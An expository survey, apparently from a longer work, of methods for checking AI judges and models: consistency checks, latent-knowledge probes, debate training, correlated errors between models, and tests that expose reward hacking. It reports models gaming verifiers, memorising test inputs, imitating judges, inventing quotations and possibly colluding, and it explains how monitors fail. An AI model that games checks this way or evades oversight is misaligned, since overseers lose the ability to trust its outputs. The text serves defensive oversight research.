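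### Are intransitive ties always errors?

*TrustJudge* counts a violation when a judge ties A with B and B with C but not A with C, or when A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. The table shows the percentage of sets of four or five responses with at least one violation. The usual method judges each pair in both orders and counts a flipped verdict as a tie, while *TrustJudge* adds up the probabilities from the two orders.

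| Judge | Sets of four, usual method | Sets of four, TrustJudge | Sets of five, usual method | Sets of five, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4 | 8.1 | 54.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 3.8 | 37.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2 | 1.9 | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 2.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

The rates are higher for sets of five partly because five responses contain ten possible trios, while four responses contain only four. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute most of the violations to ties. Some of those ties must come from the usual method of recording flips as ties, so the method itself creates part of the inconsistency shown in the table.

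A low violation rate alone doesn't show that a judge is good. A judge that always preferred the longer response would have no violations, as long as no two responses were the same length. But the new method also agreed more often with the human-checked verdicts, by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the judge.

A judge may rate A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, but find a difference between A and C. Whether this is an error depends on what "tie" means. If it means that two outputs have the same meaning, or exactly equal quality on a single scale, then A and C must also tie, and the judge got at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

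But if a tie means that the judge cannot tell which output is better, small differences can add up. Suppose three reports cover 10, 11 and 12 of the relevant facts, and a judge notices only gaps of two or more. It ties the first report with the second and the second with the third, but correctly prefers the third to the first. Calling the first and third equal would make the verdicts transitive by hiding a real difference. *TrustJudge* itself allows the program to declare a tie within a tolerance, which can produce the same pattern as the similarity thresholds discussed at the start.

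The pattern can also be reasonable when quality has several dimensions. A judge may consider a sonnet with a spelling mistake neither better nor worse than a good poem on another subject. Correcting the mistake improves the sonnet but doesn't necessarily make it better than the other poem.

Some sets of verdicts are contradictory even for a judge that calls a tie when the quality gap is within a threshold. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C is more than twice the threshold, so A must beat C. For the same reason, no fourth response can tie with both A and C. An overseer could check for these contradictions without counting every intransitive tie as an error.

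Feng and colleagues use a stricter measure, the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking with ties. When people judged six similar answers to each question, an average of 6.5 of the 30 verdicts would have had to change. Some of these were probably real inconsistencies, since people also contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs. Others may have been reasonable ties between slightly different answers.

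An overseer that needs a full ranking can fit the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model to all the verdicts instead of grouping tied responses. In these models, a tie is evidence that two responses are close in strength, and ties need not be transitive. For the three reports, the fitted strengths would put the second between the other two, even though the judge could not distinguish it from either.

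## Consistency checks when nobody knows the right answer

On the hardest questions, a judge comparing two responses may have no idea what a good response looks like, and there may be no reference answer. An overseer can then ask the model several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. Nobody knows who will win the next election, but a forecaster that gives one party a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning has made a mistake.

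Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave such checks a general form. For a model f and inputs x₁, x₂ and so on,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A consistency check uses a relation P between the inputs, which people can verify, and a relation Q that the true answers must satisfy whenever P holds. In a negation check, the second question is the opposite of the first (P), so the two probabilities must add up to 1 (Q). In a paraphrase check, the questions ask the same thing (P), so the answers must be the same (Q). If the outputs violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Software testers have long used the same idea, called metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output they can't easily work out.

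### Two judgements of equivalence

A paraphrase check needs two judgements of sameness, one about the questions and one about the answers. Suppose an overseer asks a medical model how much of a drug an adult may take in a day, then rewords the question and asks again. If the reworded question is about a single dose, two correct answers will look like a contradiction.

| Step | Effect of a false merge | Effect of a false split |
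|---|---|---|
| Comparing the questions | a false alarm, because different questions have different answers | a missed error, because the overseer discards a valid test |
| Comparing the answers | a missed error, because a contradiction passes as agreement | a false alarm, because two wordings of one answer look like a contradiction |

A lenient judge therefore raises false alarms when it compares questions and hides errors when it compares answers. To avoid false alarms, an overseer should use a strict judge for the questions and a lenient one for the answers, though it will then miss some errors. Fluri and colleagues similarly preferred checks that a model can fail only by making a mistake.

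### Chess, forecasts and court cases

The rules of chess determine when two positions are equivalent. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board produces an equivalent position, so a chess engine should give both the same evaluation. The evaluation is a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so a program can compare two of them by subtraction. Fluri and colleagues ran this check on 200,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%.

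Another check is to play the engine's recommended move and have the engine evaluate the position again. The evaluation should stay about the same. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of its winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after it played the move it recommended. A beginner who couldn't find the right move could still see that one of the estimates must be badly wrong.

Such failures become rarer as the engine gets stronger, but only slowly. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for positions that cause failures found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling.

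Questions about the future are harder to pair up. For the paraphrase check, GPT-4 wrote three versions of each of 104 questions, and the researchers removed the bad versions by hand. They then measured how often a model's forecasts violated each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
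| Monotonicity (a running record for 2036 can't be slower than the one for 2032) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, P(A given B)·P(B) = P(B given A)·P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Results from asking the identical question four times suggest that random variation explains less than a fifth of the paraphrase violations. Imperfect paraphrases may explain a few more. In one published pair, one version asks whether the Cavendish banana's share of exports will fall below half "by 2035" and the other asks whether it will do so "before 2035". Some readers would include the year 2035 in the first but not the second. That difference could hardly justify a gap of 20 points, but the pair passed a manual check despite it.

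Fluri and colleagues tested a small model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact in the case seldom changed the model's verdict, but paraphrasing the fact it weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts, compared with only 7% of its "violation" verdicts.

A check can also use an ordering between two inputs, so nobody has to certify that they are equivalent. If one suspect's criminal record is plainly worse than another's and nothing else differs, the first suspect should not get the more lenient decision. GPT-3.5-turbo broke this rule for 78 of 1,560 suspects, refusing bail and then granting it after the researchers made the record worse.

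### How well violations predict accuracy

A violation proves that a model has made an error, but an overseer comparing two models also needs evidence on whether the more consistent one is more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested this on questions with known outcomes, 242 from prediction sites and 1,000 based on news articles. GPT-4o turned these into sets of logically related questions, and another language model call rejected the sets whose logic was wrong.

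They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a is the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its opposite, the profit is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This measure is zero when a and b add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give 0.057, because mistakes cost a bettor more when the odds are extreme.

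They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). The table shows how strongly violations correlated with this score across the models. A high correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate. The conditional check requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q.

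| Measure | Prediction sites | News |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

On the news questions, the negation and paraphrase checks predicted almost nothing. One likely reason is that a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything, by answering 50% to every question. That strategy passes seven of the ten checks, but it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

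By the profit measure, the ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. A second measure, based on statistical testing, did clearly better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The sample of models was small, and some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be better at everything.

Forcing a model to be consistent didn't make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably on other checks or on the real outcomes. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who rewards consistency in training may therefore get a model that passes the checks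 without being any more accurate.

### Letting a judge certify the questions

People can't check paraphrases by hand when a program generates thousands of them, so *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a language model to check them. The paper tests whether a model that answers from a supplied document stays faithful to it when the user rephrases the question. Programs searched for rephrasings that made the model depart from the document. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite then judged whether each rephrasing and the original question entailed each other, with nothing important added or omitted.

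This test ruled out most apparent failures. One search method kept only rewrites whose embeddings were close to the original's. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.90, it always found rewrites that seemed to defeat two small models, but the judge rejected 92% of them for the first model and all of them for the second. Even with a minimum of 0.99, the judge accepted only about a quarter of the rewrites for the first model and a fifth for the second. An overseer that relied on embeddings to judge equivalence would have reported mostly false alarms.

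The judge was about as reliable as a human annotator, but neither was very reliable. Two annotators labelled 150 examples, and the judge agreed with them (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 and 0.64) as well as they agreed with each other (0.63). Taking either annotator's labels as correct, between a tenth and a fifth of the rewrites that the judge accepted asked something different. One of the paper's example attacks changes a question about the total number of shares of common stock into one about the "total number per share". Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer the second question, and the paper presents this as a failure, although declining was reasonable.

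Rewrites that the judge wrongly certified as equivalent are more common among the failures a search finds than among all certified rewrites. Suppose the judge certifies 1,000 rewrites, 50 of which ask a different question. If the model changes its answer on 4% of the true paraphrases and 80% of the others, the overseer sees 38 real inconsistencies and 40 false ones. A judge with 95% precision can therefore produce a list of failures that is about half wrong, so a person should read the pairs on the list before anyone acts on them.

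The failure rates Sharma and colleagues found are so high that some of the failures are surely real. In the hardest test, where the documents contained deliberate falsehoods, certified rewrites led GPT-5-mini to give unfaithful answers to 70% of the questions it had originally answered faithfully.

### From consistency to truth

An overseer who trusts a model because it answers consistently is relying on an argument like this one:

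1. The questions have the same true answer.
2. The model gave the same answer to all of them.
3. A model that didn't know the answer would probably have given different ones.
4. Therefore the answer is probably true.

The first two premises are the two judgements of equivalence. The third carries most of the weight, and it is often false. Let r be the probability that a model's answers agree when its first answer is right, and w the probability that they agree when it is wrong. Then

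odds of being right after agreement = odds before × r/w

Suppose the model is right half the time and repeats its right answers 95% of the time (r = 0.95). If it repeats its wrong answers only 10% of the time (w = 0.10), agreement raises the probability of being right from 50% to 90%. But the models in Chejarla's tests repeated their wrong answers 41% to 77% of the time. Agreement raises the probability only to 70% when w is 0.41, and to 55% when w is 0.77.

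Falsehoods that a model has learned are the hardest errors for consistency checks to catch. Paleka and colleagues note that Raj and colleagues (2023) found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

Inferring an error from inconsistency doesn't require the third premise, because a real conflict between answers proves that at least one is wrong, however the model produced them. A consistency check can therefore give an overseer a strong reason to distrust a model, but only a weak reason to trust it.

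Using more kinds of check strengthens the case for trust somewhat. A negation check exposes a model that says yes to everything, and a conditional check exposes one that always says 50%. A model with one isolated false belief may contradict itself when asked about causes and consequences. But a coherent set of false beliefs passes every check, and so does a lie that the model has thought through. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might help detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. They didn't test this, and the assumption may hold less well for models that can plan their answers carefully.

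### Looking for consistency inside the model

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show how a set of answers could be both coherent and false. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might let a thief replace the diamond and tamper with the camera. The system must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict the video, but the video doesn't show it.

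Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network trained to answer questions about what is happening in the vault. People can train it only on cases simple enough for them to know the answers. It might learn to report what the system has worked out, or to say what a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies give the same answers in simple cases.

In the tampering case, the second kind of reporter would answer that the diamond is on its pedestal, that nobody has taken it and that the camera works. Paraphrases and negations would reveal no inconsistency, because a fooled person can still have coherent beliefs about the vault. A consistency check would help only if it happened to include a question that exposed a contradiction in those beliefs.

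Other researchers have looked for consistency in a model's internal activations instead of its answers, hoping to find what it knows even when its output is false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, call their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". The model reads both, and a program records the activations and normalises them, which removes much of the difference caused by the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A small function called a probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the answer is true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, training minimises

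(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is a negation check. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Training uses no labels, so nobody needs to know the answers.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this loss doesn't single out truth. The proof works for any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the letter k. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, then setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero for every question. The probe therefore gets a perfect score even though it ignores whether the answers are correct.

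To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS should have found whether each review was positive, but its accuracy on that question fell to chance, and many of the 50 training runs produced a probe that identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice about the film, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's.

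These prompts made the distraction hard to miss. One described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and a model trained to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when Alice's opinion appeared several times. The proof also shows that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them. Still, consistency seems to contribute little to CCS's success. In the original experiments, a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most, with no consistency term, did 97% to 98% as well as CCS. Both methods find truth when truth is the most prominent difference between the examples, and an overseer without any known answers can't tell when it is.

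### Comparing outputs the overseer could not produce

A weak overseer can check a strong model's consistency if comparing answers is easier than producing them. This is true of chess evaluations and probabilities. With programs, the advantage shrinks as the problems get harder, since o4-mini wrongly judged programs equivalent far more often on hard contest problems than on easy ones. The advantage may be even smaller for long proofs or research plans. The overseer can ask for a short answer, such as a number, but then the check doesn't cover the reasoning. It can also have strong models help with the comparison.

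In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Researchers at OpenAI tried this in 2019 with people as the debaters, and found that a dishonest debater could often win by being vague. Suppose a debater claims there are five primes up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The true number is four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Each half sounds defensible, but together they count 5 twice.

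They dealt with this through cross-examination. The honest debater may ask an earlier copy of the opponent, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, a question such as whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, and "between 0 and 5" also includes 5, the two ranges overlap and the numbers can't simply be added. If it says no, only 7 is left in the second range and that half of the claim is false. If the copy and the opponent give different answers, the honest debater can show both to the judge.

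The judge then only has to decide whether two answers are the same, which takes no knowledge of primes. A judge that wrongly treats different answers as the same lets a debater get away with changing definitions, while one that wrongly treats equivalent answers as different makes an honest debater lose for using different words. Yes-or-no questions reduce the risk of these errors, but two copies that always say "yes" would never disagree. One remedy is to ask one copy the question and the other its negation.

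Under cross-examination, a dishonest debater can stay consistent only by committing to one definite claim, which the opponent can then attack, so the method doesn't have to assume that consistent answers are true. The method fails if the argument is so long or confusing that neither debater can find the flaw, a problem the OpenAI researchers left open. They also tested it only informally, with human debaters.

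### Debate as a training reward

A simpler form of debate, without cross-examination, has now worked in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Flash Lite, provided the reward without access to reference answers. The researchers used those answers only to measure accuracy and to train a third model for comparison.

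In the ordinary set-up, a solver called Alice writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in favour. In the debate, a critic called Bob argues that the solution is wrong before the judge votes, and receives 1 − r. The same network plays both roles.

Without Bob, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Alice had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and late in training nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, and the judge's verdicts remained about as accurate as before. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that and the peak without Bob.

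The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues rightly consider the stability more important. A developer without answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so can't stop training at the right time. When the researchers instead showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the ordinary set-up, so giving the judge something to compare was not enough to produce the stability.

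The critic, Bob, can also exploit the judge. Without a length limit, Bob won nearly every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. In a post about the paper, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed without such limits. They add that even with the limits, Bob used capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against Alice. The limits may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations, and training went better when Alice could reply.

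Debate also relies on the two sides competing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. Here both sides are the same network, so even without collusion they may make the same mistake, which would likely go unchallenged.

### When models share mistakes

Using a model from another developer as the critic, or as a second opinion, should help, but only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

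CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would, by chance, both be right on 64% and pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, a total of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42.

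Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The researchers had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without reference answers, and the marks correlated strongly with the judge's similarity to each model, as measured by CAPA (0.84 on average). Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a capable judge resembles other capable models, which deserve higher marks. But correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

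CAPA also rose with capability. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones agreed with similarly accurate models from other developers more than their accuracy alone would explain. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the tests were all multiple choice, so it is uncertain how far the trend extends to current models and longer answers. If the trend continues, agreement between developers' best models will become weaker evidence as overseers come to depend on it more.

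Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models make the same mistakes. If the two models with 80% accuracy were independent, only one agreement in 49 would be on a wrong answer. If instead they are both right on 70% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 10%, they agree on 80% of the questions, and one in eight of those agreements is on a wrong answer.

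CAPA alone doesn't show how often agreement is wrong, because it counts agreement on correct answers too. Two models that were both right on 78% of the questions and shared a wrong answer on 2% would have the same accuracy and the same CAPA of 0.42, but only one in 40 of their agreements would be wrong. An overseer has to count shared wrong answers directly, on questions whose answers it already knows, to learn how far it can trust agreement.

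## Using equivalent tasks to expose reward hacking

A response that exploits a flaw in the verifier gets accepted, so the verdict alone can't reveal the exploit. But an overseer can change the task into an equivalent one and check whether the response still passes. A real solution should, while an exploit often depends on a detail of the original version. Like the consistency checks in the last section, this doesn't require knowing the right answer.

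Overseers can make three different comparisons of this kind:

| Comparison | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| One output under two equivalent verifiers | only one verifier accepts it |
| One output under a loose and a strict verifier | only the loose verifier accepts it |
| An output and a rewrite with the same content | the original scores much higher |

The first comparison gives the clearest evidence, because two equivalent verifiers must agree about every real solution. In the second, the strict verifier may be rejecting a real solution. The third depends on whether the rewrite kept the content. reWordBench used the third kind of comparison to find flaws in reward models, whereas the aim here is to catch responses that benefit from such flaws.

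### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) introduced isomorphic perturbation testing, which makes the first comparison. In each task, a model is given descriptions of some trains, labeled eastbound or westbound, and has to find a logical rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. A model can also just answer that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. Both answers give every train the right label, so an extensional verifier, which checks only the labels, accepts both.

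The isomorphic verifier renames every train and car (train0 becomes t1, for instance) but keeps the colours and other attributes. It then applies the model's original answer to the renamed trains. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is called train0 any more. An answer that passes the first verifier but fails the isomorphic one counts as a shortcut.

Some shortcuts look like rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or one of several other cars it listed by name. This only lists the eastbound trains indirectly, and renaming the cars exposes the shortcut.

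The researchers gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows some of the results. The last column includes only answers that passed the isomorphic verifier.

| Model | Shortcuts, two easier levels (of 500) | Shortcuts, medium (of 250) | Shortcuts, hard (of 250) | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
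| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

GPT-5 nano took a shortcut on 74% of the hard tasks. A verifier that checked only the labels would have scored it at about 77% on those tasks instead of 3%.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. The eight models without such training produced none, but three of the eight RLVR entries also produced none, and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. The two OLMo models are more informative because OLMo-3.1 had more of the same kind of training as OLMo-3 and produced 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 produced none. The test also doesn't show why a model took a shortcut. A model may list the trains only because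 it couldn't find the rule.

A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier that supplied the reward. When the extensional verifier supplied it, both verifiers' scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points, where the maximum reward was 10. When the isomorphic verifier supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

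### Loose and strict verifiers

Verifier fuzzing tests a verifier for exploitable flaws before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses a program that generates many right and wrong responses, gives each to a loose and a strict verifier, and collects those that only the loose one accepts. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and a response mentions 12 first but ends with "Final answer: 15". A loose verifier that reads the first number accepts it, while a strict one that reads the marked final answer rejects it.

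Ray wrote deliberately flawed verifiers for three kinds of task. They accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. These rates don't estimate how often real verifiers fail, because Ray designed the wrong responses with such flaws in mind. The method is more useful for showing which repairs matter. Requiring a marked final answer cut the number of wrong mathematics answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28. Adding a check for contradictory final answers removed none of those 28, and then tightening the numerical tolerance removed them all.

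Ray also tested Math-Verify, the library described earlier. It accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those ten contained the right value but didn't present it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on how much the required format matters. A stricter verifier rejected all ten and still accepted the 40 correct answers. On a wider range of formats, a stricter verifier could easily reject some correct answers, as the earlier results on rule-based verifiers suggest.

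Finding an exploit in a flawed verifier takes very little searching. A program that tried responses from a fixed collection found one within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials with the flawed mathematics verifier. Another program repeatedly kept and varied the responses that earned the most reward. It reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of its final responses. Ray did not train a language model, which would usually have to produce an exploit itself before learning from it.

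A response that passes a loose verifier but fails a strict one may still be correct, and even if it is wrong, it may not be an exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on short Python problems with about three tests each. During training, 2,821 rewarded programs failed a separate set of about a hundred tests per problem. Zhang confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others may have failed because of faults in the extra tests.

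Even the wrong programs looked like honest mistakes, since the model made the same mistakes before training and they did not become more common over 400 steps. Another copy of the model, trained on the extra tests, scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new problems. The loose tests overstated the model's ability, but training on them did not lead the model to exploit them in this short experiment.

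Telling exploits from mistakes is even harder in large projects. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as joining two database tables or grouping rows. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked in combination, as the specification also required. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

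Some of this was clearly hacking, as when one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. But an agent can also have a gap if it builds every feature honestly and fails to make them work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were honest. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. Its monitor also reads the program and looks for fixed return values or values copied from the visible tests.

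### Changing format and content separately

Essays and summaries have no tests to run, so an overseer has to change the text and see how the judge's score moves. The Evaluator Stress Test, from Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, makes two sets of changes to each response. In five versions it changes only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. In five others it keeps the format and changes the content, by paraphrasing or by extracting the key information. If Δ_fmt is the average drop in score after a format change and Δ_cnt the average drop after a content change, the test computes

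G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt)

and flags responses with a G above about 0.6, because most of their score seems to come from the format. One of the paper's examples is an honest summary with drops of 0.08 and 0.15, so G is 0.35.

However, the formula can fail when the content change raises the score. In the paper's example of an exploit, the format change lowered the score by 0.31 and the content change raised it by 0.12. G is then about 1.6, although the paper states that it lies between 0 and 1. The test still flags this response, but if the content change had raised the score by 0.40, G would have been negative and the test would have missed an even clearer exploit.

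The content changes are also a weak test of whether the judge rewards content. A program checks that the rewrites in both sets of changes keep the original meaning, by requiring similar embeddings and entailment in both directions. But if a rewrite keeps the meaning, a good judge's score should hardly move, even for an honest response, so G becomes a ratio of two small numbers. A more direct test would be to remove an important fact and check that the score falls.

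The audit matters a great deal. People agreed that the rewrites kept the meaning in 87% of the cases they checked.

| Audit | Exploits caught | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 82.1% | 14.8% |
| Standard | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Strict | 71.3% | 3.1% |

For language models, the paper's main result is a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on 1,200 responses labelled by people. It gives the same figures for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere it gives overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%, which are more plausible as an average. Both sets of figures come from three detectors used together: the stress test, one that tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with people's, and one that looks for invalid reasoning. Removing the stress test lowered the combined F1 score from 0.734 to 0.694, so it helps, but much of the performance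 comes from the other two detectors.

Akter and colleagues used six detectors to look for reward hacking in 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes from games, simulated robots and other test environments, and report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. Experts had labelled 21.3% of the episodes as hacking. As the paper describes them, none of the detectors changes the task and checks whether the agent still earns the reward, so these figures are little evidence that equivalent tasks expose reward hacking. Two of the detectors also compare the reward with a measure of the true objective, which an overseer seldom has.

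### When there is no exact rewrite

All these methods rely on the two versions being equivalent. A program can rename trains or variables without changing a task's logic, but any rewrite of an essay may change its tone, emphasis or clarity. Long agent runs are also difficult to replicate because an overseer would have to rebuild the agent's whole environment with different files, customers and messages, and a small mistake could make the new task easier or impossible.

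*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution for text, which is to rewrite it twice. In one test, a reward model gave a film review full of typing errors a score of −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, and the score rose to −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors, so the change of first letter may not have caused the rise. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had the corrections, so comparing them shows that the first letter made no difference.

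This works on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the intended change. It can show which features raise a reward model's scores, but not whether a particular essay got its score through reward hacking.

### Honest solutions that fail

Changing only the names in a task can make it harder for a model to solve. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, then on the same tasks with all the names replaced by random strings. A validation program checked every plan.

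| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a similar test on block-stacking tasks. Renaming all the predicates, the words that describe how objects are related, reduced a model's success rate from 67.5% to 40.0%. The original plans were valid, so these models had not exploited a verifier. They evidently used the meaning of the names to plan, as people would. An overseer that treated every failure on the renamed version as a sign of hacking would have wrongly accused GPT-5 at least 53 times.

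Isomorphic perturbation testing avoids this problem because it checks the original answer again instead of asking for a new one. This is possible only if the answer, such as a general rule or a program, can apply to both versions of the task. If the model has to produce a new answer, the overseer needs to know how much the same change lowers the performance of models that solve the task honestly.

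### Exploits that pass

Some exploits don't depend on anything the rewrite changes. Akter and colleagues collected 150 examples each of confident falsehoods, flattering agreement with the user, and invented citations. The stress test caught 12% to 18% of them, compared with 76% of exploits that relied on format. An invented citation is just as convincing in a paragraph as in a list. Tracking the judge's agreement with people caught 67% to 71% of them, but this method requires human ratings.

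Exact renaming has a similar weakness. Helff and colleagues leave the trains' attributes unchanged, so a model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of colours and shapes instead of its name. This list of examples would pass both verifiers as long as no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, so the small gap in the second training run can't rule it out. Testing the answer on new trains would expose it.

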